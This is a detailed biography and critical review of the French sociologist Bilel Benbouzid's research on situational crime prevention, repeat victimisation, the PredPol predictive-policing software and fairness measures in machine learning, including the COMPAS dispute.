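# Bilel Benbouzid: career and research on crime prediction, fairness and the regulation of AI

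## Training, doctorate and academic posts

Bilel Benbouzid is a French sociologist of science and technology. He studies the statistical tools that police forces, companies and governments use to predict events and behaviour, and the disputes among the experts who build and judge them. He is a maître de conférences (a tenured teaching and research post below full professor) at Université Gustave Eiffel, east of Paris, and a researcher in its Laboratoire Interdisciplinaire Sciences Innovations Sociétés (LISIS). He first studied crime prevention, then predictive policing, in which police use statistical models of past crime to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. He has since extended his research to fairness in machine learning and the regulation of artificial intelligence.

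### From engineering to the sociology of science

In June 2006, Benbouzid graduated in civil engineering from the École nationale des travaux publics de l'État (ENTPE), a state school for public works, with a second degree in urban planning, according to *Dr. Bilel Benbouzid*, a biography from aivancity, the French AI school where he is an affiliate professor. He stayed in Lyon for a doctorate at ENTPE and the city's institute of urban planning.

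Sources differ on the discipline and date of that doctorate. aivancity puts it under geography, planning and urban studies, while Benbouzid, in *De la prévention situationnelle au predictive policing* (2015), lists it as a doctorate in sociology from the Université de Lyon. aivancity dates it to November 2011, while *Bilel Benbouzid*, an author's note in the online review of books and ideas La Vie des idées, gives September. The difference in discipline matters more, and it is understandable because the thesis applied the sociology of science to a subject that planners and police officers regarded as practical.

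The thesis, "La prévention situationnelle: genèse et développement d'une science pratique" (roughly "Situational prevention: origins and development of a practical science"), covered the years 1965 to 2005. Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing places and opportunities instead of offenders, for example with better locks, alarms or street layouts that leave burglars exposed. Ronald Clarke devised it in England at the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Benbouzid wanted to know how such measures became a body of expert knowledge. Four years later, he used the thesis to argue that scientific standing had helped situational prevention spread and win acceptance.

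The City of Lyon had set up an advisory committee on situational prevention as an experiment in bringing safety into urban planning, and the officials responsible for planning and for safety disagreed over it. In *Urbanisme et prévention situationnelle*, Benbouzid (2010) examined the reasons each group gave in public and how they reached agreement. He found that the committee unintentionally gave opponents of situational prevention a place to state their objections, and the discussion widened into one about what a city is for. Both groups used it to take political and moral questions back from the technicians.

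The same year he published an article in the *Revue française de socio-économie* on the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which collects reports from a large sample of households on the crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. According to aivancity's listing, the article traced the survey's change from a general indicator of crime into an instrument for analysing risk factors. Researchers can use records of who suffers crimes, and how often, to study why some households suffer several and most suffer none, which a national total alone would not allow.

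### Repeat victimisation and the road to prediction

Benbouzid pursues that question throughout the 2015 article, which marked his move from studying crime prevention to studying crime prediction. The article belongs to the sociology of quantification, which studies how numbers and statistical tools are made and how they affect society, and which owes much to the French statistician Alain Desrosières. It is about repeat victimisation, the finding that people and places that have suffered a crime are more likely to suffer another soon. The British criminologists Ken Pease and Tim Hope worked on this finding together in the 1990s but drew opposite policy conclusions from it.

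Benbouzid read the reports and papers on both sides of the dispute and questioned both Hope and Pease. He interviewed Hope at length in Vilnius in 2011 and in Prague in 2014, and Hope also wrote him an eight-page account of his own career. He never met Pease, but they exchanged many emails between 2010 and 2014. Benbouzid saw only after following the dispute in depth that he could trace the scholarly origins of predictive policing through research on repeat victimisation.

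In the mid-1980s, the Home Office engaged Pease on a project to reduce burglary at Kirkholt, a housing estate in Rochdale. Situational prevention badly needed a success. Probation officers objected to its purely defensive outlook, and police officers were hard to recruit because they were used to answering emergencies. Pease's team noticed that most of the burglaries fell on a small number of victims, so they concentrated patrols, security advice and neighbours' watchfulness on people who had just been burgled. Burglary dropped sharply, and local agencies took part with some enthusiasm. Pease and several Canadian colleagues then found that households ran twelve times the risk of another burglary in the month after one, and that the risk fell considerably after that.

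Pease next recruited econometricians at Manchester, and with Hope and the young psychologist Graham Farrell they formed a Quantitative Criminology Group to analyse the British Crime Survey. Their starting point was an identity:

Incidence = prevalence × concentration

Incidence is the number of crimes in a population over a period, prevalence is the number of people who suffered at least one, and concentration is the average number of crimes per victim. If 10 households in 100 report 20 burglaries among them, incidence is 20 per 100, prevalence is 10 per 100 and concentration is 2. Two districts can therefore have the same number of victims but very different amounts of crime. When the group sorted areas into tenths, concentration rose steeply towards the top, and a fifth of residential areas accounted for half of all victimisations in the country. The group compared these figures with a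 binomial distribution, the pattern expected if each crime were independent of earlier ones. In the worst areas the real concentration was far higher than chance could explain.

In 1993, Farrell and Pease proposed two mechanisms that could explain repeat burglaries. A house with a weak back door may attract one burglar after another, in which case each burglary is only a sign, or "flag", of a risk that was already there. Or the first burglary may itself raise the risk of the next, an effect they called "boost", because the burglar now knows the house and comes back for what he could not carry. Statisticians call these mechanisms risk heterogeneity and state dependence, respectively.

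Boost and flag leave similar patterns in survey data. The Poisson distribution, the simplest model of rare events, assumes that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. It fits victimisation data badly because the counts are too widely spread. A negative binomial distribution fits better, but it is consistent with boost, flag or a mixture of the two. In the 1970s the criminologist Richard Sparks had preferred flag and thought contagion far-fetched. In 1996 the Manchester group tried to separate boost from flag by modelling the step from non-victim to victim and the step from victim to repeat victim in one system of equations. They found no factor that distinguished repeat victims from victims in general.

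Benbouzid sees this inconclusive result as the turning point, because each researcher could interpret the numbers according to what he already believed about prevention. Pease and Farrell took it as good enough support for boost. In the early 2000s Pease began working with Shane Johnson and Kate Bowers at the new Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science, a British university laboratory devoted to situational prevention. They borrowed the Knox test from epidemiology, which checks whether events cluster jointly in space and time more than expected by chance. They found that a burglary raised the risk for homes within 400 metres for one to two months.

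The burglary research soon led to a forecasting tool, PROMAP. The program lays a grid over a territory, passes a circular window across it and scores the intensity of risk in each cell. Ordinary hotspot maps, which show where recorded crime has been concentrated, use much the same arithmetic, but their makers had chosen the settings largely for how the map looked. PROMAP's designers took theirs from the research: 400 metres, two months, and a higher risk for houses on the same side of the street. Two English police forces tried PROMAP, but its designers never found the money to develop it fully. PredPol, the Californian software that Benbouzid went on to study, uses a very similar algorithm and sold far better.

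Hope, by contrast, was struck by how many people report no crime at all and how many victims go back to being non-victims. With the econometrician Alan Trickett, he used the group's 1996 equations to simulate what happens after a first victimisation. For people whose initial risk was 0.5%, the chance of a further victimisation rose to 22%, so they were still more likely to avoid another than to suffer one. At an initial risk of 40% the chance stayed the same, and where the first victimisation was certain it fell to 60%. (Benbouzid's text describes the people with the 22% figure as the most vulnerable, but by elimination they are those with the lowest initial risk.) Hope concluded that researchers needed to explain immunity to victimisation.

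Hope's explanation was social: better-off households were the most willing to buy alarms and stronger doors, and people joined neighbourhood watch schemes where neighbours already helped one another. Safety in the suburbs therefore works like a club's benefits, which members share and outsiders cannot use. In 2012 Hope and a colleague, Norris, sorted survey respondents into classes and found that a group of non-victims made up 80% of the population but suffered only 20% of the victimisations. Sending patrols wherever the last burglary occurred does not reduce this division, and Hope suspected that it might even deepen it.

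Benbouzid presents the article as symmetrical, favouring neither camp and declining to judge whether predictive policing works. He is less successful at staying neutral between the camps than at withholding that judgment. He treats Hope's objections sympathetically throughout, but by the end he describes Pease's idea of public action as minimal and short-term, and accuses the promoters of situational prevention of blocking political debate to protect a young specialty.

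Declining to judge between boost and flag also has a drawback, because which is closer to the truth matters to anyone deciding where to send a patrol next week, and there is evidence on the question. In 1998 James Lynch and colleagues, who could follow the same respondents over time in the American survey, cast serious doubt on boost. In 2011 Johnson and the mathematician Pitcher simulated burglars moving among houses and found that fixed differences in risk alone could not reproduce the clusters in real data, which favours boost as at least part of the answer. Benbouzid reports both results, the American one only in a note, but mainly as part of a dispute over interpretation. He asks instead that experts make their disagreements public, so that the people who carry out prevention policy know what is in dispute when they adopt an algorithm, which is a sensible demand whether or not Hope is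 right.

### Posts, teaching and joint projects

In 2013 Benbouzid took a permanent post as a sociologist at the Université Paris-Est Marne-la-Vallée, which became part of Université Gustave Eiffel in 2020. He also became a researcher at LISIS, which studies science and innovation in society. *La police prédictive aux Etats-Unis dans la science, l'administration et le droit* (2018), his paper for a seminar in Lausanne, gives his rank as maître de conférences in sociology. The programme entry for *Sociologie politique de l'IA*, his opening talk at a seminar on AI at Université Gustave Eiffel in September 2024, still places him at LISIS but does not give his rank.

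At LISIS, Benbouzid broadened the question he had asked about burglary models. He co-directed INNOX ("Innovation dans l'expertise"), a project funded by the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the French public research funder. According to La Vie des idées, the project examined how far modelling and digital simulation were becoming a form of expertise that governments use to anticipate events.

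The summary by the project's funder, ANR, *Innovation in expertise. Modelling and simulations as tools of governance*, describes the promises that such tools will help govern large and uncertain problems more effectively and make it possible to act before they arrive. The project proposed to assess those promises. PROMAP, a simulation of risk that police could use as advice, was already a small example of the practice.

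According to aivancity, he has also directed a second-year master's programme on data science and digital society since 2014. His own research has also turned towards computational social science, which applies computing methods to social questions. In 2017 he co-edited a journal issue on digital sociology. His affiliate post at aivancity is in the ethics of AI. The school's biography gives no starting date for the post, and its list of his publications ends in 2019.

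Several of his collaborations dealt with online crime and fraud rather than crime mapping. With Daniel Ventre, a specialist in cybersecurity, he edited a 2016 double issue of the journal *Réseaux* on online crime, and the two wrote its opening article on how sociologists might study the subject. For the same issue, he and Sophie Peaucellier wrote about internet fraud. A separate article that year, again in victimology, examined who the victims of bank fraud in metropolitan France are and what leads them to go to the police.

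Benbouzid's work with Stefan Aykut, who studies climate and energy politics, and David Demortain, a sociologist of regulatory expertise, was closer to INNOX. They edited an issue of *Science & Technology Studies* on foreknowledge in public policy, meaning the forecasts, scenarios and models that governments act on. aivancity lists the issue as forthcoming in 2019. Benbouzid's own article for the journal, listed for the same year, was about the evaluation of predictive machines, with predictive policing as its case.

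## Testing PredPol and studying how police use it

Benbouzid's article *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, published in December 2019, reports an inquiry into PredPol that he ran from June 2013 to March 2017. PredPol, a company founded in Santa Cruz, California, in 2012, sold police forces a dashboard that marked squares on a city map, about 150 metres a side, as likely sites of future burglaries, car thefts and robberies. Its scientific founders were George Mohler, an applied mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham, an archaeologist whose parents had pioneered the geography of crime.

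PredPol's slogan was "More Than a Hotspot Tool", and its publicity emphasised that its algorithm came from earthquake science. In an essay for La Vie des idées, *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (2016), Benbouzid attributed PredPol's success to marketing. A leaked contract with the police of Modesto, California, showed that the company cut its launch price by 60% for forces that agreed to promote the product. CORTECS, a French collective that promotes critical thinking, had already published *Étude critique d’un système d’analyse prédictive* (2014). The study found that standard algorithms scored nearly as well as PredPol on open data from Chicago, but it could compare only the scores.

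PredPol kept its code secret, so Benbouzid turned to David Marsan, a seismologist at the University of Savoie in Chambéry. PredPol's researchers had adapted a method for modelling aftershocks that Marsan published in 2008. Benbouzid asked him to run the method on Chicago's open burglary records. Marsan's working notes date from April 2015, according to *À qui profite le crime ?* (2016), the French original of the essay.

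### Marsan's test and Mohler's reply

The method is a self-exciting point process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events nearby. It gives the risk at a place (x, y) and a time t as:

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

The risk λ is the expected number of events per unit of area and time. The background rate μ depends only on place, so alone it is effectively a hotspot map. The function g represents contagion. The sum adds an amount for each earlier event, depending on how near and how recent it was and on its magnitude, Mᵢ. If a street has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a week and a break-in round the corner three days ago adds 0.01, the street's risk is 0.03. The two terms match the "flag" and "boost" explanations of repeat victimisation.

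Nobody can observe which burglaries were triggered by earlier ones, so the modeller has to estimate it. Gilmour (2019) sets out the usual procedure in *Self-Exciting Point Processes and their Applications to Crime Data*. The modeller starts with a guess at μ and g, then works out how much of the risk at the moment of each burglary came from the background and how much from each earlier burglary. A burglary on the street in the example would count as two-thirds background and one-third triggered. The modeller re-estimates μ and g from those shares and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. Marsan's version estimates the shape of g from the data, whereas earlier models fixed it in advance.

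In Marsan's best model, contagion accounted for 1.7% of expected burglaries. The rest came from the background, which a hotspot map already shows. He concluded that there were strong reasons to doubt such models could outperform a simple smoothed map of the same data.

Marsan was more troubled to find that burglaries in 2015 did not follow the pattern of 2014, because the model assumes that the process stays the same over time. He measured the average distance between pairs of events as the number of events occurring between them increased. The distance grew steadily for earthquakes, but he saw no clear trend for burglaries, and their average differed from one year to the next. He suggested that burglars might have changed their methods or, where police patrol by prediction, might be reacting to the patrols, whereas earthquakes do not react to forecasts.

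Marsan sent his analysis to Mohler, who replied on 3 September 2015. Mohler called Marsan's earlier work influential and conceded that he had seen the branching ratio vary from 0 to 0.5 between cities and types of crime. This ratio is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers, and also the share of all crimes that are triggered, so Marsan's 1.7% is near the bottom of Mohler's range. Mohler agreed that modellers should choose such values by cross-validation (testing a model on data not used to fit it), and that a simpler model might then perform better.

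Mohler also objected that Marsan's model seemed to have more than 30 parameters, so it might be overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in its training data. He suggested constraining it more tightly or fixing part of its form in advance. He added that the exponential smoothing Marsan mentioned was essentially a self-exciting process without the background rate. If so, a map smoothed that way already includes some of the contagion it is meant to leave out.

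Mohler agreed that the change between years was an important problem and called it one big difference between crime and earthquakes. PredPol's researchers had tried to deal with it in their 2011 paper by letting the background vary with time, which turns the first term into ν(t)μ(x, y). Modellers often also add seasons and other outside predictors. Mohler said that separating contagion from outside fluctuations was still a somewhat open problem.

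The time-varying background answers only part of Marsan's objection, because he had reported a change in space as well as in time. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that ν(t) represents changes such as weather and season. It scales the background equally everywhere, so it cannot represent burglary moving from one district to another. Marsan told Benbouzid that contagion itself might differ from year to year, and that Mohler had chosen the easier fix.

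Benbouzid handled this exchange less fairly in 2016 than in 2019. In the 2016 essay, he presented Marsan's notes as a way to draw a response from PredPol's researchers, and said that marketing constraints kept them from raising such questions. Mohler had discussed those questions a year earlier in an email replying to Marsan. Benbouzid did not mention the email in the essay, but he printed it in the 2019 article.

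### How far the Chicago result reaches

Marsan studied one type of crime in one city and, by his own account, spent two or three weeks on it. Benbouzid overstates the similarity when he writes that Marsan used the same method on the same data as PredPol's researchers. Their 2011 paper used burglaries in Los Angeles. Mohler's own 2014 Chicago study concerned homicide and drew on 78,852 violent crimes from 2007 to 2012. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* reports that his combined model did better than fixed hotspots or contagion alone. Contagion may well matter more for shootings, which can provoke retaliation, than for burglaries.

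Other work on burglary supports Marsan's caution. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) fitted models to 2,892 burglaries, first using only population density to describe each place, then adding several other variables. The estimated contagion fell when these were added. Part of the apparent contagion was therefore due to lasting differences between places, and any estimate of contagion, including Marsan's, depends on how well the model describes the background crime rate.

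*Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It fitted self-exciting models to 7.8 million Chicago crime records, including 414,073 burglaries, and found that burglary strongly influenced later burglary in the same area. But the areas were 22 police districts, and lasting differences between districts could produce that result without any boost from earlier burglaries, so it is weak evidence about 150-metre squares. Gilmour and Higham (2021), in *Modelling Burglary in Chicago using a self-exciting point process with isotropic triggering*, improved predictions of Chicago burglary by refining how their model spreads contagion with distance. This shows that one contagion model is better than another, but not whether either is worth using instead of a good map.

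A good crime map is hard to outperform because most hotspots last. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites several studies in which clusters of crime persisted. Chicago's burglaries may have shifted between 2014 and 2015, but such a shift would hurt PredPol's forecasts as much as a map's.

### Accuracy, precision and the cost of being wrong

Benbouzid wanted to know why the difference between 2014 and 2015 stopped Marsan but not Mohler. Marsan said that a statistician hired to supply the best possible model will make it more flexible when it fails. Marsan would have asked the Chicago police what had changed, perhaps the way they counted burglaries or the habits of their officers. He studied contagion because its form gives clues to how one earthquake sets off another, and he thought prediction without such understanding led to a dead end.

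Benbouzid took a distinction between accuracy and precision from the historian of science Lorraine Daston. Accuracy is how well a model fits the process it describes, and precision is how clear its result is, whether or not it matches the world. (Statisticians use "precision" differently.) Marsan judged the algorithm by its accuracy, while PredPol's researchers judged it by how many crimes it captured for a given number of marked squares, and plotted the result against rivals such as PROMAP, the earlier British program. Benbouzid saw no reason to question the honesty of PredPol's scientists, and Marsan also thought their work was honest.

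Marsan did not run their test. His doubts about beating hotspot maps rest on the small share of contagion, and he did not count the burglaries that each method would have predicted. PredPol's researchers, Mohler and colleagues, compared forecasts in randomised field trials and reported in 2015 that their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime programmes, describes the Los Angeles trial. Three analysts, each covering one police division, placed a fixed number of 150-metre boxes wherever they expected crime, using any method they liked. The Los Angeles police relied heavily on maps of the previous seven days' crime. An algorithm that used a longer crime history could beat those maps through its background rate alone, so the trial is good evidence that PredPol improved on local practice but weak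 evidence that contagion was the reason.

Benbouzid explains the two attitudes by the consequences of a wrong forecast. Seismologists expected an earthquake at Parkfield, California, in 1988, but it came in 2004. A false alarm can cause a city to be evacuated needlessly, and scientists can be blamed for missing an earthquake, as at L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A police patrol that visits a quiet street loses only a few minutes. Sean Malinowski, the Los Angeles police captain who first tried PredPol, told Benbouzid: "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control." Benbouzid concludes that the fewer practical consequences a prediction has, the more robust it will seem. This explains well why police seldom checked the forecasts, though anyone with the forecasts and the crime reports can count how many were correct.

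### Prediction as a way to manage patrols

Benbouzid argued in the 2016 essay that police chiefs wanted a simple way to manage patrol time, which would explain why forecasts could sell without being good. He made this the theme of *To predict and to manage* (2019), an article in *Big Data & Society* on how prediction software both forecasts crime and regulates police work.

As background, the 2018 Lausanne seminar paper describes Compstat, a system New York's police introduced in the 1990s to hold commanders to account for the crime figures in their areas. William Bratton, who started Compstat in New York and later ran the Los Angeles police, described predictive policing as its next stage. But crime figures gave managers little control over what officers did on an ordinary shift, and officers under pressure sometimes falsified them. New York also set quotas for stop-and-frisks, which were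 easy to count. By Benbouzid's figures, these stops fell by 97% between 2011 and 2016. After a court found the city's practice unconstitutional in 2013, managers needed another measure.

PredPol combined its map with satellite tracking of patrol cars to count the minutes police spent in each marked square. A square stayed red until a patrol came, turned blue on the first visits and went green once officers had spent enough time there. The company's research suggested that 5% of an officer's working day was enough. A district commander could see on a screen whether officers were doing preventive work, without a quota of stops.

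Malinowski described the practice at a police chiefs' conference in 2015. Officers first logged their own time in the squares, and he thought they would exaggerate it if managers threatened them. Later they pressed a button in the car. Satellite tracking then recorded time that officers had not noticed, such as a wait at a traffic light inside a square. Malinowski counted this time because a burglar would not know why the car was there. He said the best "dosage" was 70 to 100 hours a week, with diminishing returns beyond that.

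These details make the management argument convincing as an account of what police leaders hoped for, but less so as an account of daily practice. Benbouzid faults PredPol for selling a promise of prediction, but the management tool was also partly a promise. Malinowski spoke of the "dosage meter" as something the force was going to have, and only about 100 of its 1,500 cars then carried the most exact tracking equipment. Benbouzid also relies here mainly on an enthusiastic captain and on the companies themselves.

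His comparison of PredPol with HunchLab, a rival product from Philadelphia, shows that the software also involved choices about what police are for. PredPol calculated a return on investment, using estimates of what each crime costs society. HunchLab let a police force rank crimes by its own priorities, by cost, by sentence length or through discussion with residents. In July 2016 a HunchLab data scientist told Benbouzid that one department had agreed to try discussing the ranking with residents. A force that ranks crimes by sentence length will send more patrols after drug offences, while residents might care more about crimes the courts treat lightly.

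### Under-protection and discrimination

At the end of the 2016 essay, Benbouzid argued that PredPol would direct patrols in favour of people who report crime, and that those who do not would get less and less protection over the years. The software learned mostly from victims' complaints and much less from arrests. Surveys show that many victims never complain, because they expect nothing of the police or have had bad experiences with them, and PredPol did not correct for this. Benbouzid concluded that the problem was the exclusion of these victims and not, as many feared, police discrimination.

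The first part of the claim has since gained support. In 2021 Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova built a simulation from survey data on crime and reporting in Bogotá, and ran a self-exciting model on the crimes that victims would have reported. Predicted hotspots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people reported more. This is the mechanism Benbouzid described, although the evidence is a simulation of one city.

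In 2016, the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, yet drug use was much the same across the city's neighbourhoods, according to the Maclean's article *The ethical risks in police using technology to predict future crimes*. The records showed where police had made arrests, and police had concentrated on Black and Latino areas. More patrols there would produce more arrests, which would lead the algorithm to predict more crime in the same areas.

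Benbouzid could answer that PredPol said it did not forecast drug offences. That reply is partly fair, because Lum and Isaac showed what the algorithm does with records that police generate, and victims' reports are less affected by the feedback loop. But they also showed that how much discrimination results depends on the choice of data, which a police force can change.

In 2018 PredPol's founders Brantingham and Mohler, with the criminologist Matthew Valasik, compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed the analysts. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that the software made arrests more biased than before. It cannot show that arrests were fair, because the proportions would also be similar if the algorithm and the analysts shared the same bias.

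The most damaging evidence came from PredPol's own forecasts. In 2021 the news site The Markup, working with Gizmodo, analysed millions of predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) summarises the finding that predictions were often orders of magnitude more numerous in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. These neighbourhoods received the most predictions, although one would expect many of them to receive few if low crime reporting had been the dominant influence.

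More predictions could help or harm residents. The best evidence on this is *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri's study of a large US jurisdiction. Jabri used quirks in how the police selected the marked squares to isolate the effect of the extra patrols. Serious property and violent crime fell, but racial disparities grew in traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violent crime. Benbouzid's choice between exclusion and discrimination does not account for patrols that both protect people and police them unequally.

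Poorer areas can also get too little help when crime rises. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, describe a later Chicago algorithm whose developers compared crime with arrests. Arrests rose with crime in wealthy areas, but in poorer areas they fell without a matching fall in crime, and the developers proposed sending patrols according to need. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people from community groups, research and the public sector, and some rejected this proposal because they saw policing itself as part of the harm. Benbouzid treats police presence as a service that people lack, but some of those people would disagree.

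His warning about people who do not report crime is therefore still valid, but he was wrong to contrast it with discrimination. To decide which harm is greater in a given city, researchers would need to survey victims by neighbourhood and compare the results with the forecasts and the record of where patrols went.

### The end of PredPol and the research since

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company renamed itself Geolitica the following year. In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate under 0.5 per cent. Crime is rare in any one small square during a single shift, so even a useful forecast would mostly miss. The figure also does not show how a hotspot map would have performed. Geolitica closed at the end of that year, and SoundThinking, which makes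 the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over staff and patents.

French police had less success with their own systems. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that wants predictive policing banned, reports in *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025) that the authorities had scrapped PredVol, which forecast vehicle theft, by 2018 and put PAVED, a gendarmerie system, on hold in 2019.

Forecasting by place has continued since these products ended. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing* lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a current example, and notes that there is still little research on how accurate such models are. *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) also names the quality of evaluation and transparency as central concerns, and presents its own forecasts as support for decisions, not as orders to patrol. *A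 Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes work that looked beyond police records and found that counts of crimes mentioned on Twitter roughly matched recorded crime for certain offences. Such data could cover some victims who never call the police, but it would miss those who do not post about the crime either.

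## Fairness in machine learning as a change in statistics

Every source of crime data leaves some victims out, so the builders of a predictive system have to decide which errors they can accept. Benbouzid next studied what happens to statistics when its practitioners make such decisions openly. In *L'équité dans la machine ou comment le machine learning devient scientifique*, Benbouzid (2022) argued that machine learning, in which programs learn from past cases to predict new ones, is becoming scientific by giving up metrological realism, the view that a statistic measures something that exists independently of the measuring. In *Fairness in machine learning from the perspective of sociology of statistics*, Benbouzid (2023) presented the argument to the researchers he was writing about at their annual meeting, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), in Chicago.

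Benbouzid starts from the work of Alain Desrosières, who stressed that people must agree on conventions before they can measure unemployment, for instance on whether someone who works two hours a week is unemployed. A realist, by contrast, thinks the unemployment rate exists whether or not anyone measures it, like the height of a mountain. Statisticians often treated making a calculation reliable and being open about its conventions as separate concerns, and they long took care to leave no trace of politics in their tools. Benbouzid thinks the builders of predictive systems can no longer separate the two. A model that helps decide who gets a loan or parole changes the lives of the people it describes, and nobody can test whether it is fair without first defining fairness.

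### From privacy to fairness

Benbouzid traces FairML, the field of defining, measuring and correcting unfairness in machine-learning predictions, to earlier work on privacy. Privacy researchers already had experience expressing an abstract value mathematically, and they worked with philosophers and social scientists. He singles out three women often called the pioneers of fairness research. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had treated bias in computer systems as a question of values since a 1996 article with Batya Friedman, and also developed free privacy software. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork helped create differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Latanya Sweeney wrote anonymisation algorithms and, in 2013, exposed discrimination in online advertising.

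Workshops that began in 2014 grew into the FAccT conference in 2018. Benbouzid found that researchers there must, unusually, both argue mathematically and examine the social position from which they frame their problems. The three careers illustrate this combination well, but they cannot show how common it is among engineers who build commercial systems.

The mixture changed what researchers meant by bias. In machine learning, "ground truth" is the reality outside the model, in practice the recorded answers that the model should reproduce. Engineers usually define bias as a systematic departure from that truth, which better methods should reduce. Benbouzid argues that this definition fails when the records come from an unequal society. Bias then becomes a social norm that people must decide whether to change. He cites PredPol's Brantingham, who accepted that the main ethical problem was to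 locate bias in the dealings between police, public and offenders that produce crime reports. Brantingham also accepted that biased forecasts could feed back into the data.

This argument conflates two problems. Records can be inaccurate, or they can accurately reflect an unjust world, as when a lender's files show that poorer applicants default more often. Better measurement can help with the first problem but cannot solve the second. For example, Lum and Isaac's charge that the Oakland drug records were biased was a claim about what the records did not measure.

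### Why fairness measures conflict

These questions became central to the field through a dispute over COMPAS, software that some US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the ratings were equally reliable for both groups. *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification* (2024) uses the case to show how designers can regard a system as fair while outside evaluators find it unfair.

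ProPublica and Northpointe were using different measures. Equal precision, in the statisticians' sense rather than Daston's, means that the same proportion of the people the software flags as high risk reoffend in each group. Equal hit rates mean that the software flags the same proportion of the people who reoffend in each group. Equal false-positive rates mean that it wrongly flags the same proportion of the people who do not reoffend in each group.

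An example with made-up figures (not Benbouzid's) shows why a system may be unable to meet all three conditions. In it, half of group A reoffends, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
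| Hit rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag in group A. The reason is an identity in which p is the group's reoffending rate:

False-positive rate = hit rate × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p)

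With precision and hit rate fixed at 80%, the first two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The last factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives false positive rates of 20% and 5%. To raise group B's rate to 20% while keeping its hit rate, the software would have to flag 12 more people who will not reoffend, and its precision for that group would fall to 50%. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the software produces no false positives, or it identifies no reoffenders.

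In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related theorem for risk scores. Benbouzid holds that such results leave a choice between values that no calculation can settle. He is right, but a realist can accept this too, because the conflict depends on the fact that the two groups reoffend at different rates.

He sees the researchers' own preferences as political. Moritz Hardt, one of the most influential of them, argued in 2016 for equality of opportunity. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Where the prediction is a burden, as with a high-risk flag, the equivalent is an equal false-positive rate. Hardt showed mathematically that equality of opportunity reduces a model's usefulness less than statistical parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions in every group. The software in the example fails statistical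 parity because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

Benbouzid adds political reasons for Hardt's preference. He argues that equality of opportunity involves the model's builder and user in understanding the particular task, whereas statistical parity can look like positive discrimination with no basis in merit. He thinks equal precision hardly counts as an intervention for social justice, since a competent data scientist would aim for it anyway. This understates the strength of Northpointe's reply, because fairness, and not just efficiency, gives a judge a reason to want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

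Lawyers often prefer the measure that Hardt rejected. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied European case law in 2021 and recommended a form of statistical parity that compares groups after taking relevant circumstances into account. An employer might compare men and women with the same qualifications. They wanted software to supply statistical evidence as an early warning, and judges to decide what the evidence means in each case, rather than have software correct discrimination automatically. Benbouzid concludes that developers face the contradictory tasks of pursuing a disputed idea of social justice and following a body of law that keeps changing.

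### From groups to individuals and causes

Fairness measures that compare whole groups can miss unfairness within those groups. A lender might treat men and women equally on average, and young and old people equally on average, while unfairly rejecting older women. In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the redrawing of electoral districts for party advantage. Dividing people into ever smaller groups eventually leaves one person in each. Dwork and colleagues had proposed in 2012 that a system should treat similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for each task. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose or impose that measure, and wanted it open to public discussion.

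Benbouzid takes this as evidence that fairness always rests on a political choice. But the passage he quotes from Dwork is more realist. Her team wrote that the measure of similarity expresses ground truth or, when that is unavailable, may express society's best agreed approximation of it.

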